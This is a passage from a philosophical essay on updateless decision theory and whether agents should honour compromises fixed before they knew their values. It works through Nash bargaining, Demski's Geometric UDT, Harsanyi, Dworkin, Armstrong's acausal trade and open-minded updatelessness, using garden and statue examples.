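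People who think about such agreements have no true original position to go back to. They could imagine committing when they first understood decision theory well enough to see the benefits. Or they could go back to a "logical prior", before they had worked out which values are easy to satisfy, though it isn't clear what that would mean. Even people who have hardly considered the matter probably have a rough idea of whether an early agreement would favour their values.

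In the cake example, even a rough idea of the outcome can make an agent prefer to wait. Suppose both agents believe on day one that the machine has a 70% chance of making strawberry. With fixed equal weights, agent 1 expects 0.7 × 4.4 = 3.08 and agent 2 expects 0.3 × 4.4 = 1.32. If they reset the weights on day two, agent 2 expects 0.3 × 2.4 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 1.56, so it would rather wait. Both agents prefer to fix equal weights early only if the chance of strawberry is between 37.5% and 62.5%.

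If the agents can't communicate, each also has to worry about whether the other will commit. If agent 1 commits because it expects to be lucky, that is no evidence that agent 2, which expects to be unlucky, will do the same. And if agent 1 follows the equal weights while agent 2 keeps all its own cake, agent 1 expects only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, less than the 1.7 it would get without a compromise. As Center on Long-Term Risk puts it, small asymmetries can break the link between the agents' decisions. This seems a serious problem for agents whose only reason to cooperate is that they think alike.

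Sometimes the parties really don't know their positions yet. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the US and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage through advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to agree on 5,000 each. Both countries prefer an even split to the gamble only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

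A deal made this early can't benefit from later reflection, and the side that pulls ahead will have a strong incentive to break it. But neither country has to set aside anything it knows or compare its utility with the other's.

### Guaranteeing each value a minimum

Treutlein holds that a compromise must benefit every party by that party's own prior, even if the parties are updateless. In one of Treutlein's examples, player 1 can give up 1 unit to spare player 2 a loss of 3. Player 2 has nothing to offer in return, because player 2's best option is already best for player 1. The two utility functions have the same variance, so variance normalisation leaves the scales unchanged, and maximising the total requires player 1 to make the sacrifice.

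Treutlein concludes that a rational player 1 would refuse this compromise. However, an observer with an even chance of being either player would welcome it, because the observer would be equally likely to gain 3 or lose 1. The objection therefore works only if player 1's prior already specifies which player it is.

Instead of normalising utilities, Treutlein suggests choosing an outcome directly with the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Let dᵢ be what party i gets if there is no deal. These values make up the disagreement point. Among the outcomes that give every party at least dᵢ, the solution is the one that maximises the product of the gains:

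(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

where xᵢ is party i's utility from the outcome. If you multiply all of one party's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times as large, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Nash's solution is the only rule that has this property, is Pareto optimal, treats the parties alike, and keeps its choice when other outcomes become unavailable. It also approximates what happens in a standard model of negotiation, where the parties take turns making offers and there is a small risk at each step that talks will break down.

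Demski's *Geometric UDT* treats value hypotheses as the parties in such a negotiation (UDT stands for updateless decision theory). The machine chooses a policy in three steps:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses about what is valuable.
2. For each hypothesis, calculate the expected utility if the machine simply updated on its evidence and acted on what it learned. This is the disagreement point.
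3. Find the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over these amounts.

Demski leaves open how the updating machine in step 2 would make decisions. It could maximise expected utility under its updated beliefs, or it could use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and acting as if it were true. Either way, a hypothesis has more influence on the machine's decisions as it becomes more probable.

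In the puppies and rainbows case, any policy that improves on the disagreement point for one value does worse on the other, so the machine makes whichever one humans value.

### The average and the product compared

For an example where trade is possible, suppose humans value either gardens or statues, with equal probability, and care about both possible worlds equally. Gardens are hard to make in the world where humans value them, so by the garden value, filling that world with gardens is worth 40 and filling the other is worth 100. Likewise, statues are worth 40 in the world where humans value statues and 100 in the other.

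| Policy | Garden value | Statue value | Average | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve each value in its own world | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Serve each value in the other's world | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 × 60 = 3,600 |
| Gardens everywhere | 140 | 0 | 70 | Not allowed |
| Statues everywhere | 0 | 140 | 70 | Not allowed |

A machine that updated would follow the first policy, so each value is guaranteed at least 40. The average and the product are both higher when the machine serves each value in the other's world.

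Now multiply the garden value by 4, which doesn't change anything about what garden-lovers prefer.

| Policy | Garden value | Statue value | Average | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve each value in its own world | 160 | 40 | 100 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Serve each value in the other's world | 400 | 100 | 250 | 240 × 60 = 14,400 |
| Gardens everywhere | 560 | 0 | 280 | Not allowed |
| Statues everywhere | 0 | 140 | 70 | Not allowed |

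The average now favours gardens everywhere, by 280 to 250, while the product rule's choice is unchanged. The average switches to gardens everywhere when the garden value is multiplied by more than 2.5, because filling the garden world with gardens is then worth more than filling it with statues, which is worth 100.

Which rule did better depends on what the factor of 4 means. If nobody has found a common scale for gardens and statues, the choice under the average changed only because someone wrote the numbers differently. But if gardens really matter four times as much to the people who want them, the product rule leaves out an important difference. An observer who might turn out to hold either value would prefer an even chance of 560 or nothing to an even chance of 400 or 100.

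The guaranteed minimum also includes what happens in both worlds. Under the policy that both rules chose at first, humans who value gardens live in a universe full of statues. They are better off only because they care about the gardens in the other world. If they cared about those gardens less than 40% as much as about gardens in their own world, they would do better with a machine that updated.

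With the original numbers, the average would also favour gardens everywhere if the garden value had a probability above 5/7, or about 71%. The product of gains doesn't depend on these odds here, because the updating machine learns the truth and its policy gives each value 40.

Demski suggests the rule could also weight each hypothesis by its probability. The standard way to do this, which Treutlein describes, is to raise each party's gain to a power equal to its weight. Suppose the garden value has a probability of 80% and the machine can divide a world between gardens and statues. The machine then fills the statue world with gardens and uses 18% of the garden world for gardens too. The garden value gets about 107 and the statue value gets 82, whereas the average would leave the statue value with nothing.

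Weighting by probability also makes the result depend less on how the designers list the hypotheses. If they listed three slightly different versions of the statue value, the unweighted product would include its gain three times.

### Opposed values

Demski's rule works badly when some hypotheses are exact or near opposites. If we add a hypothesis that gardens are bad, with a utility function that is the negative of the garden value, any gain for the garden value is an equal loss for its opposite. The machine can then no longer serve each value in the other's world. This happens even if the new hypothesis has a probability of one in a million, because the rule guarantees every hypothesis a minimum. With the average, the new hypothesis would cancel only a millionth of the garden value's weight.

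Two opposed hypotheses can block a trade that doesn't affect them. Suppose one hypothesis favours as many fountains as possible and another as few as possible. Serving gardens and statues in each other's worlds is still better for both of those values and leaves the number of fountains unchanged. But the product of all four gains is 60 × 60 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as without a deal. A commenter asked whether a single conflicting pair could block the whole trade in this way, and Demski agreed that it could.

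This second problem looks fixable unless one hypothesis is the opposite of the garden value. Treutlein's model leaves out players who can't gain from a deal, and the machine could similarly leave the fountain hypotheses out of the product and still guarantee them their minimum. But if one hypothesis is the opposite of the garden value, any policy that benefits gardens would give that hypothesis less than its guaranteed minimum.

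Demski expects machine learning to produce very broad sets of hypotheses, in which every utility function may have an exact opposite. No policy could then improve on the disagreement point for some hypotheses without hurting others. Demski tentatively suggests considering only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values. The remaining hypotheses would lose their guarantee, and the designers would need a good reason for leaving them out.

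Commenters also raised two technical worries. The first is that two losses multiply to a positive number. In the original garden example, making nothing gives both values a loss of 40, so it scores −40 × −40 = 1,600, which is higher than the 0 for serving each value in its own world. Nash's solution avoids this by excluding any outcome that leaves a party below its disagreement point. The second worry is that weighting by probability favours unlikely hypotheses when gains are smaller than 1. This seems mistaken, because changing the unit of a gain multiplies every policy's score by the same constant, which doesn't change their order.

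### The price of the guarantee

The machine cannot both protect every value and maximise expected utility under its own prior. After the garden value is multiplied by 4, making gardens everywhere has an expected utility of 280, while the policy the product rule selects has 250.

The selected policy is Pareto optimal, so it maximises expected utility under some other prior. Demski calls this the "fair prior" and contrasts it with the machine's "honest prior". The product rule weights each hypothesis in inverse proportion to its gain. The gains are 240 for gardens and 60 for statues, so the fair prior is 20% for gardens and 80% for statues. Under this prior, the selected policy is worth 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 100 = 160, while making gardens everywhere is worth 0.2 × 560 = 112. The machine therefore acts as if there were a 20% chance that humans value gardens, although its honest estimate is 50%.

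Demski accepts this drawback because a machine that follows its honest prior might completely ignore human values, even after seeing overwhelming evidence of what they are. Demski also remarks that in updateless decision theory, probabilities are a little like a measure of how much the agent cares about each possibility. Seen that way, an agent can use the fair prior without holding a false belief, but its weights, unlike those of Harsanyi's observer, no longer come from the odds of holding each value.

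The product rule's result also depends on when the agents apply it, because its weights vary with the gains. If the two cake-sharing agents use it on day one, starting from an expected utility of 1.5 each, they choose the plan that gives both an expected 2.2. If they wait until they learn that the cake is vanilla, they start from utilities of 1 and 2 and settle on 1.2 and 2.4. If they always wait, each can expect only 1.8. The product rule needs no common scale, but the agents still have to choose when to bargain.

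## Whether an agent that knows its values has a reason to comply

An agent that asks whether to honour a compromise already has values, and the compromise may be a pure loss by those values. Suppose a fair coin decided whether an agent would love gardens or statues. It landed heads, so the agent loves gardens. The agent has 100 units of resources, and spending r units on gardens is worth √r by the garden value, no matter who spends them. Under a compromise with equal weights, whichever agent came to exist would spend 50 units on gardens and 50 on statues.

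| | No compromise | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Garden value before the toss | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 7.07 |
| Garden value after heads | 10 | 7.07 |

Before the toss, the numbers are the same for the statue value, so the compromise is better by both values. But the agent that actually exists loses 2.93 by keeping to it, and the statue-lover never existed and can give nothing in return. In the cake maker example, the unlucky agent did exist on day one, when the deal was made.

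### Would have agreed

Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, quotes Harsanyi's view that each person has "two different sets of preferences". Personal preferences may favour your own interests and those of people close to you. The observer argument describes only the other set, your moral preferences. A garden-lover can accept that an impartial judge would split the resources and still prefer to spend them all on gardens, and the argument does not settle which preference the garden-lover should act on.

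*Contractarian ethics and Harsanyi's two justifications of utilitarianism* (2013) makes a stronger objection. It argues that Harsanyi's requirement to judge impersonally, when stated precisely, is not the weak constraint it is supposed to be, and that it generally contradicts individual rational agency.

Harsanyi thought the observer should count only people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have after due reflection and with all the relevant information. Heath complains that this standard doesn't specify how much reflection is enough. Counting only true preferences also can't help bind the garden-lover, because the veil works by taking information away, whereas a garden-lover with all the relevant information knows that it loves gardens.

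Another answer is that the garden-lover would have agreed to the compromise if asked behind the veil. Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), criticized the same argument in Rawls's theory, writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose you own a painting and would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when you didn't know its value. On Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. Your willingness to accept $100 on Monday doesn't make it fair to force you to sell at that price on Wednesday.

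Dworkin explains the mistake by distinguishing antecedent interest from actual interest. Before a race, betting on the horse that offers the best odds is in your antecedent interest, while betting on the horse that wins is in your actual interest. The compromise was in the antecedent interest of agents with either value, but breaking it is in the garden-lover's actual interest. According to Dworkin, the fact that a choice was in your interest under great uncertainty is not a good argument for enforcing it once you know much more.

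He accepts that an imagined agreement can draw attention to a separate reason to act. In his example, poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. The player who is about to win refuses to throw the hand in, although he would have agreed to do so if someone had raised the possibility before the game. His hypothetical agreement suggests that throwing the hand in is the fair solution. But then the player should do it because it is fair, and the imagined agreement gives him no further reason. If the garden-lover's imagined agreement similarly shows that an equal split is fair, the garden-lover has a reason to comply only if it cares about fairness.

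It isn't even clear what everyone would have agreed to. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, notes that Harsanyi and Rawls both predicted a consensus but disagreed about what it would be. He also points out that Americans accept some policies that treat people equally only before a draw, such as random tax audits, calls for jury service and the draft lottery during the Vietnam War. This apparent willingness to put up with losing a fair lottery may not extend to the garden-lover, who, unlike the people in a draft lottery, did not exist before the draw.

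*Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark 2000) defends hypothetical agreement against Dworkin. Most moral duties, such as the duty not to harm people, apply to you whether or not you have agreed to them. If imagining an agreement is a way to work out what morality requires, the agreement doesn't need the force of a promise.

Stark also uses the philosopher Christopher Morris's distinction between justifying a moral principle and giving people reasons to comply with it. This seems the right defence of Harsanyi, whose argument could identify the impartial choice without motivating anyone to make it. Some philosophers think that having a moral duty is itself a reason to act, so that justifying the duty would also give a reason to comply. But they would still have to show that an agent that cares only about gardens has a duty to make the impartial choice.

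Updateless decision theory seems to offer a reason to comply that doesn't depend on caring about morality. An updateless agent pays Omega in the counterfactual mugging because it wants money. If the same reasoning extended to values, rationality alone would require a garden-lover to compromise.

### Insurance sold too late

Armstrong argues in *Acausal trade* that the reasoning doesn't extend that far. He starts with Newcomb's problem, in which Omega offers you two boxes. The open one contains $1,000. The closed one contains $1 million if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the contents are already fixed, and typically leaves with $1,000. A causal decision theorist who knew this in advance would want to become someone who takes only the closed box, in order to make more money.

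Anyone who thinks about the counterfactual mugging before the toss has the same motive. But if you first hear of the game after the coin has landed tails, you can no longer profit from becoming someone who pays, and Armstrong thinks you should keep your $100. He compares this to a version in which the bet depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323. You might be briefly uncertain and able to commit to paying, but the sensible thing is to check the multiplication.

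A reasonable agent will generally make such commitments early, but an agent that doesn't exist yet can't. Suppose Omega tells you that you had an even chance of being born as someone else, with values you find stupid. Simulated versions of you and this other person could have negotiated a deal before either of you existed, and both would have gained from it. But at every moment of your actual life, you lose by keeping the deal. Armstrong concludes that it is always too late for an agent to insure itself against never existing.

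Armstrong considers the reply that an ideal agent ought to comply anyway. Someone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes can see that they would have done better as a different kind of agent, and so has a reason to change before the next prediction, but an agent that refuses to serve the values it might have had never gets such a reason. He adds that human beings aren't ideal agents and so don't have to comply, and that the agents they create don't have to either.

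This argument is convincing for an agent that has had its values from the start. It is weaker for Demski's machine, which runs for three seconds before it learns whether humans value puppies or rainbows. Its designers existed even earlier, when the insurance was still available, and could build it to follow whichever policy they judged best.

The designers also have a stake in both hypotheses, because they want the machine to serve human values whatever those turn out to be. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models a similar kind of uncertainty, in which an agent works out more precisely what it is already committed to. Someone unsure how much they care about freedom and how much about safety has a reason to protect both while they find out. The garden-lover, by contrast, already knows its values and has no stake in statues. The even odds only describe how it came to have those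 values.

Armstrong allows three exceptions, and in each of them the garden-lover can profit from complying.

- **It might be a simulation.** Suppose the garden-lover suspects that it is the simulated version, negotiating before the toss on behalf of gardens in the real world. If so, agreeing gains 7.07 − 5 = 2.07. If it is the real agent, complying costs 2.93. It should therefore agree if it is more than about 59% confident of being the simulation.
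- **Others might enforce the deal.** A large network of agents might punish anyone who breaks the compromise. The garden-lover should then comply if the punishment would cost it more than 2.93. But it would have the same reason to obey a network that enforced unfair weights.
- **The other world might be real.** If a statue-lover exists in another world, and the garden-lover cares about gardens there, the two can trade. Armstrong sees no philosophical difference between such a world and a part of our own universe that we can't affect.

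The garden-lover never has to set aside its love of gardens in these cases, because it is unsure where it is or is responding to a threat or an offer.

### Four routes to being updateless

Armstrong tests a commitment by asking whether it is profitable. People who weren't born updateless have given several reasons for acting as if they were, and some of those reasons don't depend on profit in the same way.

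Suppose you are stranded in a desert, and a selfish driver who predicts people very well will rescue you only if he predicts that you will pay him $10,000 in town. Once you reach town, paying is a pure loss, but if he predicts you won't pay, you die in the desert. So you would want to commit to paying in advance. Since you can't foresee every such problem, you could make one general commitment now to act in each of them as you would now want to commit to acting if you had foreseen it.

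The commitment covers problems you haven't heard of yet, but it reaches back only to the moment when you made it. You already had values by then, and you used them to choose it. If you expected your values to change, you could commit to giving the later ones some weight, provided that your present values favoured this. The garden-lover can't use such a commitment to choose from a standpoint that precedes its first values.

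*Caring about worlds that might have been.* You might pay Omega after tails because you care about what would have happened after heads. Perhaps you think the other world exists, or you just have preferences about it. A garden-lover with such preferences could build statues here if this led to more gardens there, but it would still want only gardens. If it also wanted statue-lovers to be satisfied, its actual values would give it a direct reason to compromise, and it wouldn't need the veil.

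*Doubt about being simulated.* Omega may predict your choice by simulating you, and if you might be in that simulation, paying could earn the real you $10,000. This conflicts slightly with the original story, in which an honest Omega tells you that the coin landed tails. It also doesn't work if Omega can predict you without simulating you. Armstrong used to argue that Omega's method shouldn't matter, but later came to think his argument was wrong. A simulated garden-lover loves gardens as much as a real one, so the uncertainty is again about circumstances.

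Some people become updateless because every alternative seems to give bad advice. Causal decision theory does badly in Newcomb's problem, and evidential decision theory does badly in a blackmail case. In the blackmail case, termites would do $1 million of damage to your house, and a reliable predictor sends you a letter demanding $1,000 if either you have termites or you would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An evidential decision theorist pays, because people who get the letter and pay turn out not to have termites.

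But paying doesn't protect anyone's house. If 1% of houses have termites, payers and refusers both face an expected $10,000 of damage. Payers also get a letter whenever they don't have termites, which costs them another $990 on average (99% × $1,000). An updateless agent compares the two policies and refuses to pay.

This last route doesn't start by requiring that the agent's present values approve of the theory, so it could in principle lead the agent to choose from behind a veil that hides those values. But the cases used against the rival theories involve money or survival, which the agent wants throughout, so they give it no reason to average over values.

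You would also still have to choose a prior. One way is to ask how far you would now endorse being updateless, but the answer would again depend on the garden-lover's own values. Even together, early commitment, caring about other worlds and doubts about being simulated probably can't make an agent act as if it didn't know something it has known from the start, which often includes its own values.

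One reader of an essay on these questions suggested that an agent might have to consider another agent indirectly, through a third. An agent that knows the hundredth digit of pi is odd seems to have no reason to negotiate with one that knows it is even, since one of them must be impossible. But an agent that doesn't know the digit would take both seriously. If the first agent takes this third agent seriously, it indirectly has to consider the second too. The reader thought the same approach could cover agents with different preferences.

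The approach is plausible for digits of pi, because all three agents could want the same things and the knowledgeable one may have been ignorant a moment ago. For values, the intermediary would have to be an agent that doesn't yet love gardens or statues. The garden-lover may never have been such an agent and has no clear reason to defer to one.

### The golden rule as a policy and as a value

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has considered a more dramatic compromise. If humanity faced a serious risk of extinction, it could hand the world over to a civilisation that had evolved inside a computer simulation, but only if the simulated people would do the same in our place. He said he found the golden rule very compelling.

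Wei Dai pointed out that such a successor could be good either because we like what it does with our part of the universe, or because our willingness to hand over control is correlated with a similar willingness elsewhere, so that beings who share our values gain control of some distant place. Christiano leaned slightly towards the second, but thought the distinction was unclear, partly because it depends on how far back behind the veil of ignorance you go. You could describe the handover either as being updateless about your values or as keeping your values and influencing what agents with other values do. Christiano suspected that this difference might be only semantic.

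The garden example suggests that it is sometimes more than that. Suppose both worlds now exist, and the garden-lover and the statue-lover each care about both. They consider spending half of each world's resources on gardens and half on statues. The garden-lover has 100 units, and the statue-lover has either 100 or 4.

| Statue-lover's resources | Garden value: no deal | Garden value: equal split | Average of both values: no deal | Average of both values: equal split |
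|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 14.14 | 10 | 14.14 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.49 | 6 | 8.49 |

When the two have equal resources, the garden-lover should accept the split under either description, if its choice is correlated with the statue-lover's. When the statue-lover has only 4 units, an agent that ignores which value it holds should still accept, because the average rises from 6 to 8.49. An agent that keeps its values and looks for a good trade should refuse, because the garden value falls from 10 to 8.49. The descriptions also give different answers when the statue-lover never exists, because there is then nobody to influence.

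An agent that does ignore its values still has to decide how far back to go. One reader of Christiano's proposal suggested asking, "could I imagine wanting that by only changing non-essential facts?" This test would limit the veil, but the agent would need a view about which facts are essential. An agent that loves gardens could reasonably say that its love of gardens is one of them.

Dai also worried about counting the same intuition twice. Someone drawn to the golden rule might respond by caring about aliens for their own sake. If they also adopt an updateless policy that gives weight to the aliens' values, they may end up too nice, or too confident that they ought to be nice.

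For example, let g be the value of gardens and s the value of statues. Suppose the garden-lover has decided, out of fairness, to care half as much about s as about g, so its utility is g + ½s. The statue-lover cares only about s. A compromise that gives the two agents equal weight then maximises g + 1.5s. With 100 units to spend and the same square-root returns, about 69 go to statues and 31 to gardens. If the garden-lover had cared only about g and left fairness to the compromise, gardens and statues would have got 50 each. The garden-lover loses out because the statue-lover's interests are counted twice, once in the garden-lover's own utility and again in the compromise.

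Christiano replied that his intuition about the golden rule came before any clear separation between values and decision theory. If decision theory explained the intuition, the intuition would be weaker evidence that he valued aliens directly, and vice versa. He thought he might still endorse some double counting. This seems a reasonable answer about evidence, but anyone who sets weights for a compromise still has to decide whether to use the agents' values from before or after the agents have made allowances for each other.

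### Commitments made in ignorance

An agent willing to defer to its earlier point of view has another reason to hesitate, because it knew so little then. For example, a person who defers to their childhood point of view may be deferring to a believer in a religion they have since rejected.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* cites the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. But the theorem assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does, and that assumption fails when others can predict the agent and respond to its plans.

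Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with Demski, argues that agents therefore face a basic trade-off between learning and bargaining power. His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If you wait to see what the other driver does, they can make you swerve by committing to going straight. This gives both drivers a motive to commit early, before thinking much about it, and they crash if both do.

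Soto doubts that more intelligent agents would escape the problem, since they would have to deal with equally sophisticated agents. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent agents could trade with one another from behind roughly the same veil of ignorance. If he is right, a garden-lover that commits to a compromise can't assume that a statue-lover elsewhere has committed to the same one.

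One reply is that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. It can learn everything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. This is correct if the earlier self considered every possibility, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that updateless decision theory makes sense only under that condition. Real agents sometimes think of new possibilities, and their earlier selves left no instructions for those.

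Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a way for an agent to deal with possibilities it had not thought of in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). In their version of Chicken, Alice faces a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor swerves if Alice is going to dare whatever it does, and dares if she would swerve in response. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. She has never imagined any other kind of predictor, so she commits to daring.

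The predictor then dares. It now occurs to Alice that the predictor might be crazy and always dare. A closed-minded agent would stick to its commitment, while an open-minded agent would ask what prior it should have had if it had thought of this possibility at the start, and follow the best policy under that prior. If p is the prior probability of a crazy predictor, daring has an expected value of −10p (−5 at even odds) and swerving has a value of −1, so Alice should swerve if p is above 10%.

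Alice is still updateless, because she doesn't count the predictor's move as evidence that the predictor is crazy. She only adds the possibility she had overlooked. But a normal predictor can exploit her by daring. This makes her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues accept this risk. The alternative is to keep a commitment that Alice now considers a mistake.

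Their proposal answers part of Soto's objection by letting an agent correct a bad prior without giving up on being updateless, though it doesn't make early commitment safe. An agent could apply the same idea to its values. Suppose Demski's machine had a prior that covered only puppies and rainbows, and then learned that humans value gardens. A closed-minded machine would have no reason to make gardens, but an open-minded one could add them to its prior and work out the compromise again.

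But Macé and colleagues don't resolve whether agents should be open-minded about their values. They note that an agent might want to become closed-minded if it expected that staying open would give it preferences it doesn't endorse now. Letting an agent revise its prior by its present standards is also risky, because a garden-lover could claim that it should have given gardens all the weight from the beginning, and it would then have no obligation to support statues. To rule this out, the agent would need principles for setting the prior that don't depend on which values it turned out to have. Macé and colleagues mention treating the possibilities as equally likely and favouring simpler ones, but they don't settle on a principle, and a garden-lover would still need a reason to adopt one that leads to fewer gardens.
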